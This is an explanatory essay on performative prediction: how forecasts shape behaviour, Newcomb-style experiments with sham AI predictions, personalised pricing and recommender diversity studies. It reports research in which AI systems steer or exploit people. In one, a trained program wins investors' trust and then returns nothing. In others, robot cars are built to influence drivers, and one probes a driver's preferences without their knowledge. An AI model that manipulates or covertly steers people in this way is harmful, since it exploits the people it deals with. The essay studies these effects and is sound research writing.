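At the stable point, the prediction exactly matches the default rate of the bank's current borrowers. But that rate is twice what it would have been for the same people at the lowest interest rate, so four more in every hundred default. The bank's score has also worsened with every round of retraining. The bank would have scored best by predicting 0%, which would have given everyone the lowest interest rate, kept defaults at 4% and earned a penalty of 0.040.

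Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it scores best on the data that results from its own use. In the bank's case this model would also be the best one for borrowers, but such a model isn't always best for the people whose behaviour it predicts. Suppose a school forecasts exam results for two groups of pupils of equal size. Without a forecast, 65% of the first group and 35% of the second would pass. Each forecast raises or lowers a group's pass rate by a quarter of the forecast's distance above or below 50%. The stable forecasts are 70% and 30%, which are exactly right and receive a penalty of 0.210. Forecasts of 80% and 20% are wrong, because the actual pass rates would be 72.5% and 27.5%, but they receive a slightly lower penalty of 0.205. By exaggerating, the school makes each pupil's result easier to guess but lowers the weaker group's pass rate.

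Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the scoring rule meets certain conditions. Under these conditions, stable models are also close to optimal ones. When people respond strongly, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic app that forecasts a jam on one road can send everyone to another, forecast a jam there the next day, and send them all back. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points reach the worst possible score.

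Comparing forecasts with results may not reveal whether the forecasts influenced the results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes while making predictions that no practical test can distinguish from the true outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, says that some methods for reaching stability may implicitly favour models that lead to less variable data, which could mean people whose behaviour varies less.

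### How much a predictor can change

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can move the people who use its service. For each action the firm could take, such as changing its ranking of videos, they average the expected change in behaviour over all n users:

(1/n) × Σ distance between what a user does now and what they would do after the action

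A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that any of the actions considered would cause. Suppose a platform has four viewers and can either promote football or hide it. Promoting it would change their daily football viewing by 30, 10, 0 and 0 minutes, an average of 10. Hiding it would change their viewing by 5, 15, 20 and 20 minutes, an average of 15. The platform's power over football viewing is therefore 15 minutes a day.

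Hardt and colleagues use performative power to distinguish learning (fitting a model to people as they are) from steering (moving people towards behaviour that suits the firm). They proved that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering, so a firm with little of it can hardly do better than learn. In their theoretical model, a monopoly that tailors its decisions to each person has the most performative power, while competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero.

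An investigator can estimate a minimum for a firm's power over its users' behaviour without knowing how the firm's software works. For example, if moving a video to the top of the page makes people watch it for longer, the platform's influence over them is at least as large as that increase. The measure includes both helpful and harmful changes, and it describes what a firm could do, whether or not it does.

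It also doesn't show how the change comes about. The bank's borrowers would default more often even if they never heard of the prediction, because higher interest leaves them with less money. Isolating the effect of knowing about a prediction requires an experiment in which people's options and payoffs stay the same.

### The two boxes

*AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment adapted from Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. Box A always held $1, and participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They were told that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. They didn't know the prediction, and their choice couldn't change what was in Box B.

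| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Person takes only Box B** | $3 | $0 |
| **Person takes both boxes** | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever the AI predicted. Causal decision theorists judge a choice by what it brings about, so they recommend taking both. Evidential decision theorists also consider what a choice reveals about the AI's prediction. If the AI is usually right, someone who takes only Box B probably gets $3, and someone who takes both probably gets $1.

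For a person who reasons this way, the best choice depends on how accurate they think the AI is. If they believe it is right with probability p, they expect 3p dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from taking both. Taking only Box B is better only if p is more than two-thirds.

Philosophers disagree about the original puzzle, which has $1,000 in one box and possibly $1 million in the other. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that in a 2020 survey, about 40% of philosophers leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. In the paper's two experiments, which gave non-philosophers a version of the puzzle, 85% gave up the smaller sum in the first but only 34% did in the second. Participants in the second experiment were told that the predicting machine used information collected beforehand, and were asked what would happen if the machine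 was wrong. The experiments also recruited people from different websites and excluded most participants for failing checks, but the gap suggests that answers depend heavily on how researchers describe the problem.

### What Naito and Shirado found

Naito and Shirado ran four online studies with 1,305 people in total. In the first, half of the 200 participants saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor and were told that an AI would predict their choice. The others were told that a spinning wheel would decide what went into Box B. Both groups had the same guaranteed dollar, but 41% of the AI group gave it up, compared with 26% of the wheel group.

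The second study, with 601 people, tested whether a more convincing AI would have a larger effect. Some participants answered eight personal questions from a chatbot, which then claimed to know what they would do next but didn't say what. Of this group, 42% gave up the dollar, compared with 45% of those who only read that an "AI system" had made a prediction and 15% of those who were told about a random generator. The chatbot therefore made no detectable difference compared with the written statement about an AI.

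In these two studies, with 801 participants in total, mentioning an AI prediction raised the share of people who gave up the dollar from 18% to 43%. The odds of doing so rose more steeply, by a factor of 3.39. Compared with always taking both boxes, giving up the dollar this often would cost the AI group 10.7% of their potential earnings if Box B always held $3, and 42.9% if it was always empty.

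No AI had predicted anything. In the first study, the software put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group, so participants who gave up the dollar got $3 and the rest got $4.

The third study gave 303 people three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire them, based on a prediction of whether they would go to interviews elsewhere. They must choose whether to accept an interview at another firm, and their choice can't affect the first company's decision. Participants made the equivalent of the one-box choice 11% of the time when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI had made one and 37% when a human expert had. People may therefore defer to predictions in general, not especially to AI. But the answers didn't affect anyone's pay, and the version of the interview story without a prediction gave people no reason to turn the interview down.

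In the fourth study, 201 people made the original choice five times and learned the prediction and the result after each round. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. The increase came from the group for whom it always predicted two boxes, where accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%.

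Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling dynamic. A simpler explanation for much of it is that these participants found Box B empty every time and learned to take the dollar. They would presumably have done the same if nobody had mentioned a prediction. It is harder to explain why 31% still gave up the dollar in the last round, twice the share in the second study's random groups. However, the fourth study had no random group of its own, so this compares people with different experience of the game.

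### Why people gave up the dollar

Naito and Shirado call the effect "predictive binding". In their account, people treat the prediction as evidence of what they will do and act accordingly. Naito and Shirado don't consider this irrational, because evidential reasoning can justify it.

The participants' own estimates make that defence less convincing. In the second study, people in the AI groups estimated on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, which is below the two-thirds needed to justify giving up the dollar. At 62%, a person should expect $1.86 from taking only Box B and $2.14 from taking both. Some individuals may have trusted the AI more, but those who gave up the dollar didn't give significantly higher estimates than those who kept it.

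Naito and Shirado conclude that people also differ in how strongly they link what they expect to do with what they then do. A statistical model that included this link fitted the choices best, though only slightly better than one based on evidential reasoning alone. The estimated strength of the link was 0.68 in the AI groups and 0.44 in the random groups, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a difference.

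One participant wrote that assuming the AI was accurate had made them "suppress" their desire for security and commit to Box B, which fits the theory well. Other comments suggest different motives. Some participants said they took only Box B to do the opposite of what the AI expected, which would have left them with nothing if they were right about its prediction. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to give up the dollar, and some may have just wanted to gamble because so little was at stake. Limited understanding of AI is a less likely explanation, since people who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar.

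The announcement also made people harder to predict as a group. The entropy of the choice was 0.62 bits in the second study's random groups, where 15% gave up the dollar, and 0.99 bits in the AI groups, close to the maximum of 1. An observer who always guessed "both boxes" would have been right 85% of the time without the announcement and 56% with it.

### When people hear the prediction itself

Naito and Shirado's participants knew that a prediction existed but not what it was. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested how people act when they see a real prediction. They trained a program on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict how much of a small sum a person would share with a stranger. In tests, it picked the correct one of three ranges 62% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some of the experiment's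 754 participants saw the program's prediction about them before deciding.

Seeing the prediction didn't significantly change how far people strayed from the predicted range. But those who received it directly from the AI gave away 31.5% of their money on average, compared with 35.8% among those who received no prediction. The content of the prediction can't fully explain this difference, because people who were told that a human reviewer had withheld their prediction also gave less, about 29%.

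Gorny and colleagues had expected people to defy the predictions to feel free. They found some sign of this in participants who generally dislike being told what to do. These participants gave less than predicted after seeing a forecast. Gorny and colleagues also cite a 1975 experiment by Hannah and others, in which people chose between card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. Those who thought the test was fairly or very accurate went against its prediction more often than those who thought it was inaccurate.

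In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) showed people badly mistaken scores that an algorithm had given them, and the people's behaviour moved towards the scores. They suggest that a score gives people a starting point for judging what others expect of them, and sometimes a convenient excuse. For example, a new employee who learns that an algorithm predicted they would perform poorly might conclude that the company will tolerate poor work. The effect appeared even when the decision-maker had overruled the algorithm, but not when they had overruled a human expert.

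Telling people about a prediction therefore doesn't free them from its influence, and may even create that influence. Naito and Shirado's participants knew the rules and were free to take both boxes, although they didn't know the AI was a sham. An employer could avoid the effect that Bauer and Gill found by keeping its scores secret, but then a worker with a mistaken score couldn't challenge it.

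## Mutual and one-sided predictability

Two drivers who both know to keep right are mutually predictable, because each can forecast the other about equally well. Predictability is one-sided when one party can forecast the other better, as when an employer scores workers in secret. Whether being predictable helps or harms someone depends on who can predict whom and on whether the two parties want the same outcome.

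### The same forecast in two games

Suppose Anna and Ben have lost each other in a shopping centre with two exits. Anna gains 1 if they go to the same exit and 0 if they don't. Ben goes to the exit he thinks she will choose and is right with probability p, so Anna's expected payoff is p.

Now suppose they play matching pennies. Each puts down a coin, choosing heads or tails. Ben wins 1 from Anna if the coins match, and she wins 1 from him if they differ. Ben plays whatever he thinks Anna will play, so her expected payoff is

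(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1 = 1 − 2p

| Chance that Ben predicts Anna correctly | Anna's payoff when finding Ben | Anna's payoff in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

In the first game, Anna doesn't need to predict Ben, because only one of them has to find the other. In matching pennies, she can protect herself by tossing her coin instead of choosing a side, which keeps p at 0.5. She could also learn to predict Ben. If they take turns guessing and both are right 90% of the time, each loses 0.8 on average when choosing and wins 0.8 when guessing, so they break even overall. If only Ben can predict, Anna still loses 0.8 when choosing but wins nothing on average when guessing.

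Most real dealings mix the two games. A shop that knows a customer well can stock what they like, and can also charge them as much as they are willing to pay. If a share w of Anna's dealings with Ben are like finding each other and the rest are like matching pennies, her average payoff is

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − 2p)

With these stakes, she gains from a higher p only if w is over two-thirds. If w is 0.8, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases her payoff from 0.40 to 0.56. If w is 0.5, the same rise reduces it from 0.25 to 0.05.

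### Steering people with a model of their choices

Ben only responds to his forecast of Anna. Someone who also controls what Anna experiences can use a forecast to change what she does next. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a system to do this. They trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people in a simple game, then trained a second program, by trial and error, to steer the imitation towards a chosen target. Finally, they used the second program on 157 new people.

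In the game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the program decided whether each square would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so neither was better. People still chose the target square 70% of the time.

The program did this by timing the rewards. It tended to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so they rarely saw the rewards they were missing. Some people tended to go back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square. The program waited until they had gone back and then used up one of the other square's rewards.

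This relied on a good model of people in particular. A program trained against a standard learning algorithm got the imitation of human players to choose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the program trained for people.

In a second task, 139 people had to press a key for one shape but not for a rarer one. The program could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about each person's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

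The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a person received 20 units and could send some to a trustee played by the program. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the program decided how much to return. One version, which 209 people played, was designed to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot in early rounds to win people's trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, which 155 people played, was designed to equalise the two sides' earnings, and it narrowed the gap between them. If someone sends 10 units, for example, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves each with 20. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore used the same method, and much the same knowledge of people, both to exploit investors and to treat them fairly.

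A later competition asked academic teams to bias people's choices in a similar two-option task, and tested the entries on a total of 3,521 people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* reports that mathematical models of choice worked better than general psychological principles. *Behind RaCaS*, one team's account of its own entry, says that people picked the target 69.8% of the time although the rewards were balanced. The team had guessed that people would be drawn to an option whose rewards followed a regular pattern, so people's liking for predictability may itself be a way to steer them.

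These were small games with little at stake, and the experimenters controlled everything the players saw. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering". Outside a laboratory, people can ask a friend, look for information elsewhere or stop playing.

### Drivers who learned to predict a robot car

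People who deal with the same machine repeatedly can also learn to predict it. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) studied 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator, who each met a robot car 36 times. The drivers earned points for making progress and avoiding crashes. The researchers programmed the car to slow the drivers down without hitting them, for example by moving into their lane. They designed its software on the assumption that the car would act first and the driver would then make the best response.

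Drivers often gave way at first. By the end, the online participants passed the car significantly more often, and those in the simulator got further along the road. The simulator drivers had already practised until they reached expert scores, so improved driving skill probably doesn't explain the change. At the roundabout, online participants rarely gave way even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had priority.

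In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues then tested three versions of the car on 20 drivers, each of whom completed 180 short drives. The first used the original software, the second added random variation to the car's movements, and the third kept estimating how each driver was adapting and planned for it. All three influenced drivers at first, but the drivers learned to get round the first two. After 30 encounters in each setting, the third was still slowing them on the motorway and crossing in front of them at the intersection.

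Drivers rated the third car as harder to predict than the others, and said they had changed their own driving more because of it. Random movements alone hadn't been enough to preserve the car's influence. Drivers lost points for progress with the third car, but it had fewer collisions at the intersection than the other two. However, the participants were all about college age, and the crashes were simulated, so nobody could be hurt.

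In another experiment in the 2022 study, 11 people carried blocks across a room, repeatedly crossing the path of a drone. One drone backed away whenever a person came within a fixed distance. Another switched at random between a longer and a shorter distance, and spent significantly less time backing away. This second drone kept the right of way by being hard to predict, whereas a robot that needs people's help does better when they can predict it easily, as in the experiments on coordination.

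A self-driving car can also provoke drivers to learn about them. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a car followed by a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second. When the car only observed, it estimated the driver's preferred speed at about 20, because the driver was stuck behind it. When it varied its driving to see how the driver reacted, its estimate rose to nearly 24. It could then pick out fast drivers and slow down in front of them until they changed lanes. The paper presents this as a way to improve traffic flow, and a driver who gets past sooner may well be grateful, but wouldn't know that the car in front had been testing them.

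### Cars that are certain to stop

One-sided predictability can also favour people over machines. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians now usually give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. If they knew a self-driving car would always stop, they could cross whenever they liked.

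Suppose crossing first is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and being hit is worth −100. If drivers give way 98% of the time, stepping out has an expected payoff of 0.98 − 2, or −1.02, so the pedestrian waits. Stepping out becomes worthwhile once the chance of the car stopping exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. Drivers therefore have the advantage because pedestrians slightly doubt that they will stop, and a car that always stops removes that doubt.

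The argument assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are self-driving, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a driver who takes advantage of their caution, but such evidence is mostly anecdotal. Pedestrians would also be unwise to rely on the cars to stop. Ionescu's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024) reports that a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco.

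Waymo has since made its cars less accommodating. One of its product directors told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). One pedestrian described a Waymo that began accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. Excessive caution also inconveniences passengers. A rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) avoided robotaxis on streets with a lot of pedestrians.

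*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a car that didn't always give way. As the car and a pedestrian approached the same point, the car's software repeatedly chose between full and half speed. The chance of slowing rose as they got closer but never reached 100%, so the pedestrian could never be sure of going first. For safety, the car moved at 0.2 metres per second and carried a person who could stop it at once. The 27 participants each crossed 20 times, taking small steps to match the car's pace.

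Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but this doesn't show who would usually win, because the experimenters kept adjusting the car's starting point to produce close contests. They had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said they had been deliberately testing the person with the stop control and wouldn't have been so aggressive without that protection. This is direct evidence that some people exploit a guaranteed stop, although it comes from only three of 540 crossings.

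The pedestrians' behaviour best fitted a model in which a collision was as bad for them as a three-second delay. Soni and Fox think that people may have been avoiding the discomfort of a car coming too close, since they knew it wouldn't hit them. They suggest that such discomfort could replace the threat of a crash. A car could then get pedestrians to give way by making them uneasy, which is safer than endangering them but still controls them through fear.

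A self-driving car need not be unpredictable in everything. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier observations of stand-offs in real traffic, where nobody could tell whether a hesitating self-driving car was giving way. In a stand-off, the car and the pedestrian both benefit from settling who goes first, so their game is more like trying to find each other than matching pennies. A car could signal clearly once it had decided to go or to stop, while leaving people on the pavement unsure whether it would give way to them. It would still have to stop for anyone already in its path.

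Cities could also respond by changing what pedestrians do. Millard-Ball mentions fences and stricter enforcement of jaywalking laws, but also suggests giving pedestrians more of the street. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece, argues instead for social disapproval of people who obstruct the cars, because they are delaying a passenger who may be on the way to work. Disapproval would protect passengers without making anyone fear the car, but it would work badly if most people thought the streets belonged to pedestrians.

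### Programs that forecast individual people

Dezfouli and colleagues needed a separate model for each game. Newer programs forecast choices in many kinds of situation. Marcel Binz and colleagues described one called Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a language model from Meta on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur forecasts a person's next choice from a description of the task and the person's choices so far.

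For people whose data it hadn't seen, Centaur gave the choice they actually made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for specialised psychological models (average log scores of −0.44 and −0.56). Centaur also predicted choices in some tasks that differed from those in its training data.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding questioned whether Centaur understands the tasks. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the same option, Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may therefore rely on patterns in the records that have little to do with the task. A company forecasting familiar behaviour might not care, but the forecasts could fail badly when the situation changes.

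Other researchers try to simulate particular people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered questions as each person. Its answers to a large social survey matched the person's own about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers only 81% of the time. The researchers divided the first figure by the second to get 85%, which many readers mistook for the share of answers the model matched.

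In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a larger set of tests, with less encouraging results. In 19 new studies, they compared people's answers with those of simulations based on the same people's earlier answers to hundreds of questions. The correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The simulations' answers also varied less than people's did. Detailed personal data helped show how people differed from one another, but did little to improve forecasts of exactly what a given person would say.

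All three projects used language models that newer ones now outperform, so these figures may improve. Even a weak forecast can be valuable to a company that uses it often enough. In matching pennies, a predictor who is right 60% of the time wins an average of 0.2 pennies per round, and a small edge like that adds up over millions of customers. Each customer deals with the company only occasionally and has no comparable record of how it treats everyone else.

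### Personalised prices

Sellers can use forecasts of this kind to set a different price for each customer. Suppose one customer would pay up to $10 for a product that costs the seller nothing to supply, and another would pay up to $6. With a single price, the seller does best by charging $6, which brings in $12 and leaves the first customer $4 better off. A seller who can forecast both limits charges $10 and $6, earns $16 and leaves neither customer better off than if they had bought nothing.

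Personalised prices can also help people who can't pay much. If the second customer would pay only $4, the best single price is $10, and that customer buys nothing. A seller who knew this could charge that customer less and still make money.

The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found both effects at ZipRecruiter, a website where businesses advertise jobs. They charged new customers randomly chosen prices, used the results to work out a price for each type of customer, and then tested these prices on other customers. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a whole lost, although more than 60% of them would have paid less. The losses fell on those who were predicted to be willing to pay more.

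New York passed a law in 2025 that requires many businesses to tell consumers when they set a price this way. The notice must read "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A retailers' association sued, arguing that the law violated free speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case, and the law took effect that November. The European Union has required a similar disclosure since 2022.

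The New York notice makes the forecasting visible but leaves it one-sided. Customers don't learn from it what data the seller used, what the seller concluded or what other people paid. Someone who sees the notice can look for another seller, or try again without signing in. But a customer who would pay $10 still pays $10 if no one else sells the product.

Customers would learn more by comparing prices with other people. In December 2025 Consumer Reports published a test in which 437 volunteers checked the prices of the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. Some prices differed by up to 23%. Instacart said that it had varied them at random and hadn't used personal data, and it ended its price experiments later that month. A shopper checking alone couldn't have discovered the differences, or known whether the higher prices had anything to do with who they were.

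### When both sides know everything

Even complete information on both sides doesn't guarantee a fair bargain. Suppose a worker would accept any wage over $15 an hour, because that is what their next-best job pays, and an employer would pay up to $25. Both know both figures. A simple model of the outcome is

wage = a + s × (v − a)

where a is the worker's alternative, v is the most the employer would pay, and s is the share of the gain that the worker can secure. If the employer can make a single offer and refuse to negotiate, s is zero and the worker gets $15. If the two are equally able to hold out, s is a half and the wage is $20. The worker can predict the employer perfectly in both cases. What the worker needs is another job offer or a union, and an offer of $22 elsewhere would raise the wage to at least $22 without anyone learning anything new about the employer's limit.

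The weaker side may even do better if both sides know less. Suppose the employer still makes the only offer but thinks the worker's minimum is equally likely to be $15 or $18. An offer of $18 is certain to be accepted and earns the employer $7 an hour. An offer of $15 would earn $10 an hour if accepted, but it has only a 50% chance of being accepted, so it would earn $5 on average. The employer therefore offers $18, and a worker whose minimum is $15 gets $3 an hour more than that because the employer doesn't know it. This worker would gain nothing by learning the employer's limit, since the employer doesn't have to negotiate. A law that made both sides reveal their figures would give them equal information but cut this worker's pay to $15.

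## Measuring whether a system has narrowed behaviour

The example gives the worker's wage both with and without the disclosure law, so we can easily calculate what the law would cost that worker. With real people, a researcher sees only one of the two outcomes. Any method for detecting narrowing therefore has to estimate what the person would have done without the system. For a feed, that means estimating what a viewer would have watched without it.

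### Estimating what people would have done

| Design | What stands in for life without the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after logs | The same person's earlier behaviour | People change for other reasons too |
| Audits with artificial accounts | Usually nothing | Nobody real is reacting |
| Counterfactual bots | A replay of a real person's record | The system may already have shaped that record |
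| Simulations | The same simulated people without the system | The results depend on how the designers think people behave |
| Randomised trials with a group held out | Similar people without the system | The two groups can influence each other |

Logs of user behaviour are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are rarely enough to establish whether the system caused a change. A viewer who watches more football in June, for example, may just be following the World Cup. Logs also tend to omit what the platform offered. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and warned that it is hard to establish what caused a change in studies without a comparison group.

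In an audit, researchers create accounts that follow a fixed rule, such as always playing the top suggestion, and record what the system offers them. They can learn that a feed serves one football clip after another, but not whether the feed narrowed anyone's viewing, because a real football fan might have watched just as many football clips without it.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) took the viewing records of 125 people and ran four bots for each person. All four bots first watched the same 60 videos from the person's record, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video and one took a random homepage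 video. On average, the bots that followed suggestions watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right material.

This is good evidence that YouTube's suggestions weren't pushing people to political extremes in early 2023, when the experiment ran. It is weaker evidence about what people would have watched without YouTube's influence. The real viewers had seen suggestions too, so the record that the first bot replayed probably included some suggested videos, and earlier suggestions may have shaped the viewers' tastes. Suggestions also couldn't change the bots' tastes, because bots have none. The study measured how partisan the videos were, so the result would have been the same if a bot had watched only moderate videos on a single subject.

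A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Researchers choose at random who gets the system, and the behaviour of the people who don't get it shows roughly what the others would have done without it. But as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, people in the two groups can still affect each other. If viewers with a new feed make a clip popular, viewers without the feed may hear about the clip and watch it too. The groups then become more alike, and the trial may underestimate the feed's effect. Outside researchers also rarely get the access they need to run such a trial.

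### Narrower people and more similar people

Suppose two users each split their viewing evenly between A and B. A year later, one watches only A and the other only B. Each user's entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0, but A and B still each have half the total viewing, so the pooled entropy is still 1 bit. A company that looked only at total viewing would see no change.

Conversely, a recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making the group's less so. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* gives the example of four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D, until a recommender leads all four to consume both A and B.

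If everyone makes the same number of choices, the two kinds of variety are related by

pooled entropy = average individual entropy + difference between people

where the last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each person's choices from the pooled choices.

| | Pooled entropy | Average individual entropy | Difference between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, before | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
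| Two users, after | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Four users, before | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Four users, after | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The two changes make choices easier to predict for different observers. After the first, an observer who knows which user is watching can predict the choice every time, up from half the time, while an observer who doesn't know predicts no better than before. After the second, an observer who knows the user predicts less accurately than before, but the best guess of an observer who doesn't is right 50% of the time, up from 25%.

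Researchers who measure only how much people differ from each other can easily reach the wrong conclusion about how varied each person's consumption is, and vice versa. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) criticise earlier work for assuming that recommenders must trade one kind of variety against the other. In their simulations, traditional recommenders mainly changed the differences between people and had little effect on the variety of each person's consumption.

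### The Spotify experiment

In April and May 2019, Spotify ran a two-week trial with 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions on the app's home page. One group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age, gender and country. The other saw podcasts chosen by a neural network using each person's music history. The trial compared two kinds of recommendation, and the analysis did not include a group that saw no recommendations.

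Besides the 28.90% rise in podcast streams, Holtz and colleagues found that the average entropy of listeners' podcast categories was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. Differences between listeners, which they call aggregate diversity, were 5.96% greater. This resembles a mild form of the case where one user ends up with only A and the other with only B.

The 11.51% figure covers only people who played at least one podcast, and it doesn't measure the effect on any particular person. Personalisation increased the number of people in this group by 36.33%, so the average partly reflects who the newcomers were. Including all subscribers doesn't solve this problem, because people who play nothing have an entropy of zero. With everyone included, personalisation seemed to increase diversity by 21.16%, mainly because more people played something.

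Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have tried a podcast in either group. Their entropy fell by about 0.1 bits. This estimate assumes that age, gender and length of membership capture the relevant differences between these people and the rest.

The measure is also crude for people who listen to very little. Subscribers who tried podcasts only because of the personalised suggestions played about 1.5 each on average. If someone plays a single podcast labelled both comedy and sport, the study counts half a stream for each and gives them an entropy of 1 bit, whereas they would get zero if it were labelled only sport. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall in entropy came from podcasts with fewer labels.

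The experiment changed only the home page, but people in the personalised group also played 10.47% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and their own library. Among people who listened there, diversity was 3.31% lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect what people look for on their own. However, the row of suggestions disappeared once someone had played a podcast, so anyone who wanted the next episode had to find it another way. Some of this effect may be people returning to a programme they had found on the home page.

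The results may not apply to other services. An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found nearly the opposite pattern in sales, with individual variety unchanged or higher and total variety lower. That experiment tested adding a recommender, whereas Spotify's replaced one set of recommendations with another.

### AI agents that choose for people

Some people now let an AI agent make choices for them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, tested how this affects the variety of those choices. Their first study used records from 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, they made 50 pairs of pages the user followed and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick one page from each pair. They gave a generic agent no information about the user, and gave a personalised agent the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user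 followed and a summary of the user's posts.

The researchers compared these picks with random ones from the same pairs. Both agents favoured popular pages, the generic one by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised one by 0.08. Both also picked from a narrower spread of topics, the generic one by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised one by 0.31.

But someone who loves Taylor Swift and quite likes road trips wouldn't choose between them at random. The second study therefore asked 348 people to make their own choices. They picked 10 to 15 items from a list of 150 films, and did the same for 150 books and 150 podcasts. The agents then chose the same number from the same lists, and the personalised agent worked from a summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT.

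| Compared with people's own choices | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for less popular items | 2.20 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Spread across topics | 0.29 higher | About the same |
| Difference between the items chosen | 0.29 higher | 0.18 lower |

The figures are in standard deviations. In both studies, the generic agent tended to choose popular items, and the personalised agent chose a narrower range than the generic one. Compared with having no agent, the personalised agent reduced the spread of topics in the first study but not in the second, and it chose more popular items in the first and less popular ones in the second.

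Agents also chose more popular and less varied items when they picked them one at a time instead of all at once. Personalised agents did the same when they could see what the person had already chosen from the same list. Agents mostly didn't make unusually varied choices for people whose own choices were unusually varied.

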